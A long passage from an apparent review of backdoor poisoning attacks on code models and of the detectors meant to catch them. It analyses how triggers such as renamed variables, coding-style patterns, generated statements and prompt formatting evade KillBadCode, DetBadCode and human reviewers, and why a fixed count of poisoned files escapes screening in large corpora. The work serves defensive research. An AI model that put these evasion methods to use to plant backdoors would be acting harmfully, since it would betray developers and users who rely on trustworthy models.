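### Letting a cleaned model return samples

Sun and colleagues propose another way to reduce the loss of clean code. The defender trains a model on the data that survived the screening and uses it to predict the labels of the flagged samples. If the prediction matches a sample's existing label, the sample goes back into the dataset. They report that this lowered the FPR on their four tasks but took extra time, and they give no figures.

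The method depends on the model's accuracy. In clone detection, clean CodeBERT has an F1 of 98.71% and gives the attacker's label to only 1.61% of the inputs with a trigger. At these rates, nearly all the false alarms should return to the dataset, along with about 15 of the 901 poisoned samples.

On Devign, the same procedure could restore the backdoor. A clean CodeBERT is right about 63% of the time, so the procedure would return only about 63% of the wrongly flagged functions to the training set. More seriously, the clean model labels 30.82% of the triggered functions "non-defective", which matches the attacker's false labels. About 67 of the 219 poisoned functions would therefore return too, more than three times as many as Lee and colleagues used in a working attack. A defender could return samples only when the model is very confident, but nobody has published a test of that rule.

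### Clean data also ties tokens to labels

One objection to DetBadCode's label test is that tokens can be tied to labels without any attacker. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) trained a simple classifier on Devign using only word counts, ignoring the order and structure of the code. The classifier was about 63% accurate, within 4.4 percentage points of the best recently published methods and close to CodeBERT's result in the KillBadCode tests. The words in Devign must therefore carry a good deal of information about the labels.

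Some of that information may be legitimate, since certain functions are dangerous, but much of it may be accidental. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) draws on earlier studies in which variable names, method names and formatting tokens correlated spuriously with vulnerability. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found artifacts in another vulnerability dataset, such as particular buffer sizes, that occurred in only one class. Devign could have a similar weakness because it combines two projects, FFmpeg and Qemu. If one has a larger share of defective functions, names specific to that project will correlate with label 1.

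Some uninformative tokens will also look tied to a label by chance, and *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) proves a lower bound on how many. The number grows with vocabulary size and token rarity, and shrinks as the dataset grows. As a rough guide, 0.135% of values in a normal distribution lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so about 43 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 would pass a threshold of 3 by chance.

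DetBadCode tests only the ten tokens that KillBadCode has already selected, so the probability that at least one of ten unrelated tokens passes by chance is only about 1.3%. Real biases in the data are a bigger problem than chance, because more data makes them more statistically significant.

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues described natural backdoors, which show that such biases can affect a model much as a planted trigger does. In code search and code summarization, every natural trigger they list for CodeBERT contains at least one token with a Z-score above 3. The trigger for the target word "file" includes `filename`, with a Z-score of 6.50, and the trigger for "data" includes `data`, with a Z-score of 17.77.

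They then removed one token at a time from the trigger. With the full trigger for "file", the average snippet ranked 30.99% of the way down the search results. Without the biased token `filename`, it dropped to 40.86% of the way down, while removing unbiased tokens generally changed little. Biased tokens therefore contribute to the trigger's effect, but they do much less on their own. The five most biased tokens worked only slightly better as triggers than random ones.

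A high Z-score doesn't show that an attacker planted a token. BadCode makes planted tokens even harder to tell from ordinary ones, because it chooses suffixes like `rb` that already occur with the target word in clean code.

DetBadCode still has some protection against deleting clean code, because it flags a token only if the token is both surprising and tied to a label. The name `filename` occurs in 3.66% of the Python samples in CodeSearchNet, and a reference model should predict it easily in most of them. The tokens most likely to be flagged wrongly are rare project-specific names that occur mainly under one label. If one of these passes both filters, DetBadCode deletes every function in which the name looks removable, and most of those functions will have the same label.

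Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that deleting such functions is not a reliable way to weaken a natural backdoor. They used KillBadCode without the two new filters. In defect detection, it lowered the success rate of natural triggers from 68.1% to 62.5% for UniXcoder but raised it from 37.7% to 43.6% for CodeBERT. In code search, it weakened the triggers only moderately for all three models. Retraining the finished models to ignore the triggers worked far better, bringing the average success rate in defect detection down to 3.0%, but it only covers triggers that somebody has already found.

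The label test gives DetBadCode one clear advantage on clean data. KillBadCode always returns ten suspects, whereas DetBadCode can reject all ten and delete nothing. How often it does so is unknown, because Yuan and colleagues report results only for poisoned datasets. A defender could find out by running DetBadCode on a trusted benchmark in the same language and counting the tokens that survive both filters. If three or four survive in the benchmark, finding the same number in a suspect dataset is weak evidence of an attack.

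## Triggers made of ordinary-looking names and statements

KillBadCode and DetBadCode look for tokens that make code harder to predict, so an attacker who knows this would try a trigger that looks ordinary. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes the attack weaker, because a model can't learn much from a token that appears everywhere. Their evidence supports this for a very common single token but doesn't cover combinations of tokens. Attacks that rename the variables of each function differently get most of their samples past KillBadCode.

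### Why a common word makes a poor trigger

A model learns a backdoor when the trigger predicts the attacker's output. Suppose a token occurs in a share $f$ of the clean samples, and the attacker adds it to every poisoned sample, at a poisoning rate of $\pi$. Among all the samples that contain the token, the poisoned share is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If 1% of samples are poisoned with a trigger suffix that also occurs in 0.1% of clean samples, 91% of the samples containing the suffix are poisoned, so the suffix nearly determines the output. The token `get` occurs in 61.48% of the Python samples in CodeSearchNet. If it were the trigger at the same poison rate, only 1.6% of the samples containing it would be poisoned, and the model would learn from the other 98.4% to ignore it.

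Yuan and colleagues tested this in code search by poisoning the data with `get` instead of `rb`. The code looked more natural with `get`, with a perplexity of 2.49 compared with 3.34 for `rb`, but the attack failed. Snippets with `rb` ranked on average 4.71% of the way down the search results, compared with 52.14% for snippets with `get`. A clean model ranks snippets with a suffix at about 46%, so `get` gave them no advantage.

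The test covers one task and one token, `get`, which is an extreme choice. By the formula above, a token that occurs in 5% of clean samples would have a poisoned share of 17%, and one that occurs in 1% would have 50%. Tokens in that range are common enough to look normal and might still be distinctive enough for a model to learn. Yuan and colleagues don't report results for any of them.

### Combining common tokens

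The argument also assumes that the trigger is a single token. The table shows how well several tokens together identify poisoned samples at a poisoning rate of 1%, assuming that each token occurs independently in 10% of clean samples.

| Tokens in the trigger | Clean samples containing all of them | Poisoned share of samples containing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% |
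| 3 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 99% |

Three common tokens together are as informative as one rare suffix, and ordinary code would seldom contain all three by chance. KillBadCode scores each token separately, so it may not flag any of them. If it did flag one, it would discard 10% of the clean code. A 4-gram model also can't detect an unusual combination if the tokens are more than three positions apart.

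Treating tokens as independent is a simplification, because tokens in real code tend to occur in familiar groups. The attacker would therefore need a set that programmers rarely use together, and a model that reads the whole function might assign such a set a low probability.

There is good evidence that models can learn combinations, such as the `Math.sin` statement, which misled a clone detector only as a whole. *AKRASIA* (2026), an attack on code models that reason before they answer, includes a trigger made of a comment and a piece of dead code, which works only when both are present. However, this combination is not natural, because the comment consists of rare English words. The natural backdoors that Chen and colleagues found are closer to the case in the table, since they are sequences of existing tokens that can steer a model even without poisoning.

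Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that an attacker can make up for an ordinary-looking trigger by poisoning more samples. They compared several triggers on Devign, including constant unfolding, which adds only digits, brackets and arithmetic signs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when they chose the poisoned functions at random.

| Trigger | Unpoisoned model | 0.1% poison | 0.3% poison | 0.5% poison |
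|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifier | 63.4% | 89.2% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| Fixed dead code | 56.7% | 60.6% | 89.6% | 92.9% |
| Constant unfolding | 58.1% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 84.5% |

With 66 poisoned functions (0.3%), the renamed identifier worked almost every time, while constant unfolding had barely any effect. With 109 functions (0.5%), constant unfolding worked too. At a 2% poisoning rate, Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate on CodeBERT of 94.13% for constant unfolding and 99.80% for renaming.

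The trade-off between naturalness and strength therefore seems real, but it is a matter of degree. Constant unfolding might instead be hard to learn because it changes so little of the function, not because its tokens are common. Extra poisoned samples normally also make a trigger easier to detect, but this helps the defender only if the detector reacts to the trigger at all. Neither KillBadCode nor DetBadCode has a published result on constant unfolding.

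### Triggers chosen to fit their surroundings

Yuan and colleagues also tested KillBadCode on two attacks meant to evade it. BadCode-PPL uses the same five suffixes as the mixed version of BadCode, but places them where they are most predictable to a language model. MixUp, which they adapted from an attack on English text, searches for a word that fits the surrounding code and is close in meaning to a hidden trigger, here `rb`.

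| Task | MixUp: recall | MixUp: FPR | BadCode-PPL: recall | BadCode-PPL: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 95.67% | 9.15% | 96.55% | 12.23% |
| Clone detection | 100% | 5.32% | 93.64% | 7.45% |
| Code search | 94.06% | 5.99% | 94.31% | 6.32% |
| Code repair | 96.19% | 1.12% | 95.23% | 2.17% |
| **Average** | 96.48% | 5.40% | 94.93% | 7.05% |

Here, for the first time in the paper's own tests, KillBadCode's recall on compilable triggers fell below 100% with its recommended settings and a clean seed set, though the losses are small. At 1% poison, about nine of the 219 poisoned functions in Devign would survive screening under MixUp, fewer than the 21 that Lee and colleagues needed. In clone detection, about 57 samples, or 0.06% of the dataset, would survive under BadCode-PPL. Lee and colleagues found that 0.07% was occasionally enough for a renamed identifier on that task, and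 usually enough when they picked the samples carefully.

Yuan and colleagues give no ASR for either attack, before or after cleaning, so it is unknown whether any backdoor remained. If the more natural triggers were too weak to plant a backdoor, finding 95% of them would do little to support their argument.

The attacks are also less well adapted to the detector than they appear. Both used CodeBERT to measure how natural the code looks, but the earlier comparison of token scores showed that CodeBERT poorly predicts what KillBadCode's 4-gram model will flag. BadCode-PPL also reuses the same five suffixes, so their scores still add up over the dataset. Recall was probably below 100% because one rarely chosen suffix missed the top ten, or because the tokenizer sometimes merged a suffix with the name before it.

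A stricter test would judge naturalness with a 4-gram model like the detector's own and report the ASR alongside the recall.

### Statements written by a language model

CodePoisoner's most advanced option uses CodeGPT to generate a new statement for each poisoned sample, based on the code before it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model under attack learns to recognise CodeGPT's style, since the samples share no fixed name or line. Against CodeBERT, the attack success rate was 98.25% in defect detection, 97.34% in clone detection and 100% in code repair. Against a simpler network, it was 89.38% in defect detection.

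There are published results on these triggers for three detectors. Li and colleagues tested ONION and CodeDetector at a 2% poisoning rate, and Yuan and colleagues tested DetBadCode on Devign, where their standard poisoning rate is 1%. The first two FPRs are calculated from precision and recall. The last two columns show what each detector's rates would give on Devign with 219 poisoned functions.

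| Detector | Recall | FPR | Clean functions lost per poisoned one found | Poisoned functions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 10.5% | 53% | 500 | 196 |
| CodeDetector | 40.8% | 1.4% | 3 | 130 |
| DetBadCode | 94.22% | 23.52% | 25 | 13 |

CodeDetector's precision was 37.7%, but it would miss 130 poisoned functions. The backdoor would probably survive, since Lee and colleagues got an ASR above 90% with 109 functions poisoned with dead code. DetBadCode would miss only 13, but it would discard about 5,100 clean functions. Its two filters evidently helped much less here than with grammar-based dead code. Yuan and colleagues attribute the high FPR to the trigger's many context-related tokens, which also occur in clean code.

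A recall of 94% is surprising for triggers that are all different. It is probably this high because CodeGPT often generates the same tokens. Li and colleagues found that most of the tokens CodeDetector flagged were frequent in CodeGPT's output. DetBadCode can add up the scores of such tokens over the dataset, much as it does with the function names in grammar-based dead code.

Yuan and colleagues list an ASR of 97.66% next to these results without saying clearly whether they measured it before or after cleaning. It is almost certainly for the undefended model. If it were for the cleaned model, 13 functions would have produced a nearly perfect backdoor, whereas Lee and colleagues got an ASR of only about 60% from 21 randomly chosen functions with dead code.

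CodeGPT is an old and small model. A stronger model could write more varied statements, which should lower DetBadCode's recall, but variety might also make the trigger harder to learn. No published test of these detectors covers triggers written by a stronger model. A trigger based on a language model's style also becomes less rare as more programmers use that model, so ordinary code could set it off.

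### Different names in every function

AFRAIDOOR, the attack by Yang and colleagues, chooses misleading variable names for each function separately. If the attacker wants the model to output "load data", AFRAIDOOR might rename a variable from `path` to `data`. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar attack called STAB, which chooses all the names in a function together and is designed to work even when the attacker doesn't have the victim's training data.

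These attacks avoid the problem with `get`. The model can learn from a general tendency in the names, many of which already have some connection with the output, so no single name has to predict the output.

Chang and colleagues ran KillBadCode on three collections of Python code at a 5% poisoning rate. The models either predicted a function's name or summarised the function. The FPRs below are calculated from the published recall and F1, and are approximate because those values are averages over several versions of each attack. The last column gives STAB's ASR on PLBART, a pre-trained code model, before and after KillBadCode cleaned the data.

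| Task and dataset | Fixed dead code: recall / FPR | AFRAIDOOR: recall / FPR | STAB: recall / FPR | STAB's ASR: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Py150 | 99.99% / 16% | 27.20% / 13% | 23.02% / 18% | 76.89% / 70.17% |
| Names, CodeSearchNet | 100% / 13% | 25.40% / 15% | 21.25% / 20% | 94.55% / 85.24% |
| Names, PyTorrent | 100% / 14% | 29.30% / 13% | 23.97% / 12% | 79.43% / 72.01% |
| Summaries, Py150 | 100% / 19% | 24.15% / 15% | 19.87% / 21% | 79.65% / 74.68% |
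| Summaries, CodeSearchNet | 100% / 16% | 22.73% / 16% | 18.45% / 22% | 96.63% / 91.25% |
| Summaries, PyTorrent | 100% / 17% | 26.15% / 15% | 20.73% / 17% | 83.67% / 76.67% |

For fixed dead code, these results independently confirm the recall that Sun and colleagues reported for KillBadCode, but the false positive rate is much higher than the 3.10% they found on Python code. Grammar-based dead code gave almost the same figures. After cleaning, neither kind of dead code ever activated the backdoor.

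Against STAB, KillBadCode did little better than chance. In the two summarisation tests on Py150 and CodeSearchNet, it flagged clean functions slightly more often than poisoned ones. It did somewhat better against AFRAIDOOR, flagging poisoned functions about 1.5 to 2 times as often as clean ones. The ten suspect tokens were probably almost all ordinary. Each poisoned function has its own new names, so there is no recurring token whose scores can add up.

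Cleaning therefore hardly changes the share of poisoned functions. In the first row of the table, KillBadCode removes 23% of the poisoned functions and about 18% of the clean ones, which lowers the poisoning rate from 5% to about 4.7%. Chang and colleagues report an average ASR of 73.2% after the defence when the attacker and the victim use different data.

DetBadCode can't fix this, because its filters only narrow down what KillBadCode has already flagged.

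Chang and colleagues report even lower recall on STAB for the other two detectors. ONION found 1.89% to 7.34% of the poisoned functions, and spectral signatures found 1.23% to 5.12%. But their version of spectral signatures looks weak, because it found only 16% to 39% of the functions with fixed dead code. Yang and colleagues' version found about 95% in summarisation and 89% in name prediction, also at 5% poison. A better version might detect more of STAB, but Yang and colleagues' version found only 1.42% of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned functions in summarisation and 29.81% in name prediction. With CodeBERT as the victim, AFRAIDOOR's ASR after cleaning was still 96.35% in summarisation and 76.58% in name prediction.

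The trade-off with attack strength also appears here. In the study by Yang and colleagues, fixed and grammar-based dead code reached an ASR of 100%, compared with 94% to 99% for AFRAIDOOR. STAB reached 77% to 97% in the table. Some of that success may not come from poisoning, since names selected to mislead one model can sometimes mislead another. Measuring how often STAB's renamed functions fool an unpoisoned model would settle the question, but Chang and colleagues don't report this.

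*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) covers attacks that change only the style of the code and don't need new names.

### Natural to people, natural to a model

A trigger that looks ordinary to a programmer can still be hard for a language model to predict, and the reverse also happens. Li and colleagues asked ten computer science students with three to five years of development experience to rate 100 clean samples and 100 with each kind of trigger. Two students spent about 30 seconds on each sample, scoring its naturalness and counting the lines that looked abnormal. The table also includes ONION's recall from the same paper.

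| Samples | Naturalness | Abnormal lines | ONION's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.852 | 1.41 | – |
| Renamed identifier | 0.836 | 1.49 | 56.1% |
| Constant unfolding | 0.833 | 1.56 | 58.2% |
| Written by CodeGPT | 0.798 | 1.63 | 10.5% |
| Dead code | 0.747 | 1.83 | 47.1% |
| Rare string such as "cf" | 0.543 | 2.56 | 72.0% |

(The paper describes the naturalness scale as running from −1 to 1, but then says that a score of 2 means the code is fine.)

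ONION's results matched the students' ratings for "cf" but not for the other triggers. The students rated CodeGPT's statements as less natural than renamed identifiers, but ONION was far less likely to flag the statements. KillBadCode caught every renamed identifier in its own tests, although the students could hardly tell samples with renamed identifiers from clean ones.

The small differences in the table don't mean much. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, and the students saw more than one abnormal line per sample even in clean code. With 30 seconds per sample, they also had little time to notice a strange name.

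Yang and colleagues gave three software engineers much more time. For each type of trigger, every engineer searched a set of 375 functions without knowing what the trigger looked like. They found all the functions with fixed dead code, 88.89% of those with grammar-based dead code and 4.45% of those with AFRAIDOOR's names. These percentages fit 15 poisoned functions per set, which would mean that two engineers found one AFRAIDOOR function each and the third found none. The engineers spent an average of 126 minutes on the AFRAIDOOR set, compared with 44 on the fixed trigger and 67 on the grammar-based one.

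Their comments explain the gap. One engineer noticed the same exception-handling statement three times, then used the editor's search to find the other copies. Searching didn't work for grammar-based triggers, so another engineer had to reread the code to look for similar statements. AFRAIDOOR's triggers had no pattern to look for, and one engineer ended up marking functions that merely looked messy.

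This is strong evidence that people struggle with AFRAIDOOR, but the paper's statistics need care. It reports a false positive rate of 97%, which seems to be the share of flagged functions that were clean. If the engineers had flagged 97% of the clean functions, they would have flagged most of the poisoned ones too. The paper also gives a p-value below 0.01 for the difference in working time, but with three people per condition, the smallest two-sided p-value an exact rank-sum test can produce is 0.1.

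Repetition helped the engineers much as it helps KillBadCode. Human review is therefore a weak backup for the attacks KillBadCode misses, because those attacks avoid repetition.

### When the model reacts to odd code in general

All these detectors rely on the model having learned to react to particular tokens. A preprint from July 2026 suggests that the model may instead learn to react to anything that looks unusual. In its experiments, CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python, was trained by adding small adjustable matrices to the network while its original weights stayed fixed. Some triggers were comments in ordinary English, and others were CodePoisoner-style changes to the code, such as renamed variables, constant unfolding and dead code.

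At 5% poison, three comment triggers learned together worked about 91% of the time, and each produced almost exclusively its own malicious code. Triggers made by changing the code were less effective and less specific. A model trained with renamed variables as its only trigger produced malicious code for 58% of inputs with renamed variables, but also for 42% to 50% of inputs with four other changes that were not used in its training. A model trained with only constant unfolding produced malicious code for 45% to 49% of inputs with each of the five changes.

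The preprint concludes that these models had learned a link between abnormal code and malicious output. That is possible, but the experiment lacks an important control, because the preprint doesn't report how often the models trained on a single code change produce malicious code for unmodified functions. A model trained on all five changes did so 17.5% of the time. If the rate for a single-change model were close to 45%, the model would be producing malicious code at random rather than detecting abnormal code. Writing 2 as `(1+1)` is also a very mild abnormality. The model trained on renamed functions didn't fit the pattern. It hardly reacted to any trigger in this test, with a rate of 5% for its own, although another table in the preprint gives 55.5% for the same trigger and poisoning rate.

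If the conclusion is right, finding the trigger's tokens would still be enough to clean a dataset, because the detector only has to identify the poisoned samples. Confirming a suspect token by inserting it into test code, as CodeDetector does, would be harder, because a harmless but unusual token could also set off the backdoor. The detector would then discard every clean sample that contains that token. A defender also couldn't rely on a list of known triggers to protect a finished model, since an attacker could activate the backdoor with an odd name that never appeared in the training data. After cleaning a dataset, it would make sense to test the new model with several kinds of unusual code as well as the detected trigger, and compare the results with those for unmodified code.

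## Triggers with no odd token, and training data for code generators

KillBadCode and DetBadCode both look for suspicious tokens, but a trigger can also be a coding style. A C programmer can add 1 to a counter with `i++`, `++i`, `i += 1` or `i = i + 1`, which all do the same thing as standalone statements. If an attacker uses one of the rarer forms throughout the poisoned samples, a model can learn to associate it with the attacker's output. The tokens in `i = i + 1` are among the most common in C, so a list of suspicious tokens would not reveal this trigger.

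Code generators are also hard to protect by screening their training data, partly because there is so much of it that a few hundred poisoned files barely affect statistics computed over the whole set.

### How well style triggers work

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, a December 2025 study, lists 25 code patterns of nine types, including how programmers name variables, where they declare them, how they increment a counter and how they write loops. The researchers counted the patterns in The Stack, a large collection of public code, and treated a pattern as rare if less than 10% of samples contained it. In C, 21.13% of samples contained `i++` and 1.73% contained `i = i + 1`.

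Rarity matters here for the same reason as with tokens. In one test, the attack's average success rate fell below 50% when 60% of the clean samples already contained the trigger pattern. With rare patterns and CodeBERT, the attack success rates were:

| Task | Style, 1% poison | Style, 5% poison | Style, 10% poison | Fixed dead code, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 93.72% | 98.86% | 99.45% | 100% |
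| Defect detection | 70.46% | 93.17% | 95.50% | 99.78% |
| Translation from Java to C# | 78.31% | 96.24% | 97.17% | 90.63% |
| Code repair | 97.65% | 99.68% | 98.68% | 100% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack also succeeded at least 92% of the time on CodeT5 and on a 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder.

These figures don't show the large differences between patterns. On Devign with 1% poison, unusual ways of increasing a counter worked only 6% to 11% of the time, while names that start with an underscore worked 96% of the time. Two weak patterns together could be much stronger than either alone. The exact values are uncertain because the paper gives success rates from 58.56% to 86.32% for one loop pattern at the same poisoning rate, apparently on the same task.

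### Detection results, and a claim about KillBadCode

The study tested four detectors that examine the internals of a trained model. They were activation clustering, spectral signatures, BadActs, which looks for neuron activations outside their normal range, and DAN, which measures how far a sample's internal representation lies from those of clean samples. The table gives recall and false positive rate (FPR) at a 10% poisoning rate.

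| Detector | CodeT5, dead code | CodeT5, style | StarCoder, dead code | StarCoder, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 40% / 26% | 16% / 23% | 100% / 0% | 48% / 26% |
| Spectral signatures | 44% / 4% | 19% / 4% | 23% / 4% | 30% / 3% |
| BadActs | 52% / 5% | 17% / 4% | 62% / 5% | 2% / 5% |
| DAN | 73% / 4% | 21% / 4% | 62% / 5% | 3% / 5% |
| **Average** | 52% / 10% | 18% / 9% | 62% / 3% | 21% / 10% |

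In three of the eight tests on style triggers, the detector flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones. With StarCoder, however, spectral signatures found more of the samples with style triggers than of those with dead code.

None of these detectors uses perplexity, but the study's review of earlier work states that KillBadCode is ineffective against structural style triggers and traditional dead code. The study supports this claim by argument rather than measurement. It reasons that an n-gram model processes only a few tokens at a time, and that each short stretch of such a trigger looks plausible even if the whole is odd.

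The evidence on dead code contradicts the argument. KillBadCode found nearly every sample with dead code, both in its developers' tests and in later independent tests by Chang and colleagues.

The argument is more convincing for style triggers. If an attacker replaces `i++` with `i = i + 1`, deleting any one token usually breaks the statement, so most deletion scores should be negative. Any positive scores would go to tokens such as `=` and `1`. If one of those reached the top ten, KillBadCode would delete nearly the whole dataset. Naming styles may be an exception, because an unusual prefix or variable name can produce a recurring token. The study's claim covers only the eight pattern types that don't involve names.

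Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, DetBadCode, may be less effective when an attack changes the style of the code or restructures it without adding explicit trigger tokens. They report no test of this either, so neither paper measures the size of this weakness.

People also found style triggers difficult. The study divided 20 participants with a computer science background into two groups and took a majority vote in each. The groups found 42% and 50% of the samples with style triggers, compared with 92% and 100% of those with dead code. More than half of the samples they flagged for style were clean. (The paper mentions ten poisoned samples per trigger, but the percentages fit twelve.)

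### Counting constructions, or rewriting them

A defender could use a parser to count constructions, then apply DetBadCode's label test to those counts. Suppose `i = i + 1` occurs in 1.73% of Devign's clean functions, split evenly between the two labels, and an attacker adds it to 219 functions labeled "non-defective". The construction then occurs in about 406 functions with that label and 187 with the other, which gives a Z-score of about 9. Deleting every function that contains it would remove all the poisoned ones and 1.73% of the clean ones.

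Real data would be messier than this calculation. If the programmers of Devign's two source projects have different habits, some harmless constructions will also correlate with a label. Checking all 300 pairs of the 25 patterns would cover triggers that combine two of them, but an attacker can choose a pattern that isn't on the list.

A defender who rewrites all the code in one style doesn't have to find the trigger. In the study's test with a loop pattern as the trigger and a 5% poisoning rate, converting those loops to a different form lowered the attack success rate from 89.09% to 7.15%, with no loss of accuracy. Standardising an unrelated coding habit left the success rate at 88.95%, so the rewriting has to cover the habit that the attacker used.

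The study also reports that success rose to 99.23% when the defender happened to impose the trigger's own form on all the code. This is hard to explain, because a pattern that appears in both clean and poisoned samples should predict the label poorly, as the study's own test of common patterns showed.

The researchers also asked ten general-purpose language models to rewrite 100 poisoned samples for each attack in a standard style. Depending on the model, this removed the style triggers in 48% to 77% of cases, dead code in at least 93%, and the altered names from AFRAIDOOR in at least 92%. The AFRAIDOOR result is promising, since KillBadCode missed most of that attack's samples. However, the researchers checked only whether the triggers survived, and didn't train new models on the rewritten code. Rewriting also leaves the attacker's false labels in place, and it would be expensive for millions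 of files.

### Code generators have no label to compare

A code generator learns either by predicting the next token in ordinary files or from pairs of requests and answers. This data has no class labels, so DetBadCode's label test does not work on it.

A defender could make a substitute by running a security scanner over the corpus, then checking whether a suspect token is more common in the files the scanner flags. This would work only for attacks whose output the scanner can detect. One of the attacks below makes the model write "less than" where the user asked for "greater than", which a scanner would not flag.

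### Triggers in comments and prompts

A code generator also reads English, in comments and in users' requests, and an attacker can put the trigger there. The July 2026 experiments with CodeGen-350M showed that comments can make effective triggers.

Yuan and colleagues say that DetBadCode isn't suitable for triggers outside the code itself. One likely reason is that English is much less predictable than code, so in a file that is mostly code, many harmless words in the comments would get positive deletion scores. Removing the comments would remove the trigger, but also text from which the model learns to follow requests. Scoring comments separately with a language model trained on English seems more sensible.

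ONION was designed for English, and its results on prompts are mixed. It stopped most attacks through short prompts for hardware code, but did much less well in *SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025). *SABER* attacked a model that turns a programming request into reasoning steps, which a second model uses to write the code. It poisoned up to 6% of the first model's 9,000 training examples. A small formatting change in the request triggered the poisoned model to reverse a comparison in its reasoning, so a program meant to find the largest number might find the smallest.

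Jin and colleagues compared SABER with two older attacks that insert a meaningless word once or several times. The table shows attack success at a 6% poisoning rate, before and after ONION filtered the requests.

| Trigger | First test set: before / after | Second test set: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| SABER | 80.95% / 61.90% | 72.73% / 63.64% |
| One meaningless word | 47.62% / 28.57% | 59.09% / 40.91% |
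| Several meaningless words | 76.19% / 57.14% | 68.18% / 63.64% |

The 61.90% in the paper's abstract is SABER's success rate after filtering, not the share of triggers that ONION missed, although the abstract describes it as "bypassing 61.90% of automated detection". The test sets were also tiny, as the percentages fit 21 requests in the first and 22 in the second. In the first set, ONION stopped four successful attacks for each of the three triggers, which cut SABER's successes from 17 to 13. In the second, it stopped two for SABER, four for the single word and one for the repeated word. These results suggest that ONION worked poorly on all three attacks, and they give little evidence that SABER is better at escaping it.

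The difference for human readers was much clearer. Three graduate students found an average of 3.17% of the requests with SABER's trigger, compared with 85.71% for the single word and 100% for the repeated one. Two of the students apparently found one SABER request each, and the third found none. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the students flagged clean requests, so it's unclear whether the obvious triggers also made the students suspicious of harmless text.

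*AKRASIA*, a study from September 2026, describes an attack in which the attacker alters the user's prompt on its way to the model. The training data is unchanged, so screening it can't reveal the attack. The study tested ONION and two other defences on six recent models. On five of them, ONION reduced the attack's success rate from between 86% and 99% to between 55% and 75%. On the sixth, GPT-5.5, the success rate was 4% without a defence and 14% with ONION.

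A defence that checks a model's output for consistency did better on most of the models. It lowered the attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 5 from 92% to 9%, but on one of the Qwen models the rate rose from 87% to 99%. All these figures come from the study's multiple-choice questions about code, so they are weak evidence of how the defences would perform when a model writes whole programs.

### What 250 files add to a total

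Researchers usually describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main models were each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

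At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared when fine-tuning an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples the attack needed.

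The main experiment tested a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, so planting insecure code might take more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The poisoned documents in the main experiment would also have been easier to find than most, because each contained hundreds of random tokens, which should give the whole document a very high perplexity. A file with one insecure function and an ordinary-looking comment wouldn't stand out in that way.

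KillBadCode has a serious problem if the number of poisoned files stays fixed as the dataset grows, because the totals for ordinary tokens grow with the dataset and the trigger's total does not. The next table calculates this effect using the invented numbers from the earlier worked example, in which each occurrence of the suffix `rb` added 0.09 to its total and a token needed 3.6 to reach the top ten in a dataset of 10,000.

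| Files in the corpus | Total for 250 occurrences of the trigger | Total needed for the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.5 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 22.5 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 22.5 | 360 |
| 10,000,000 | 22.5 | 3,600 |

On these numbers, KillBadCode would miss the trigger in any corpus of more than 62,500 files. In a corpus of ten million, the trigger would have less than 1% of the total required for detection.

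The published token scores support the same conclusion, if they are averages per occurrence. The common token `name` would then need about 10,200 occurrences to match the total score for 250 occurrences of `rb`. In ten million files, that is only about one occurrence per 980 files.

Getting the trigger onto the list of suspected tokens is a bigger obstacle than computing time or false alarms. At the speed KillBadCode reached on CodeSearchNet, ten million functions of similar length would take about 28 hours. The false alarms might be tolerable too, since a developer with ten million files could probably do without 1% of them.

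Ranking tokens by their average score instead of their total would keep the trigger's score from depending on the size of the corpus. But a large corpus contains thousands of rare names that each belong to a single project, and many of them would also have high averages.

A defender could also screen the corpus in parts, grouped by author or repository. If all 250 poisoned files fall into a group of 25,000, the poisoning rate in that group is 1%, the same as in KillBadCode's main tests. But an attacker could spread the files over many accounts. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* also recommends checking where code comes from, including unusual patterns in who submits it. This might reveal a group of accounts created for the attack.

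Screening should work better on the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. In a set of 10,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones make up 2.5%, and at that rate KillBadCode could easily find a repeated suffix or line of dead code.
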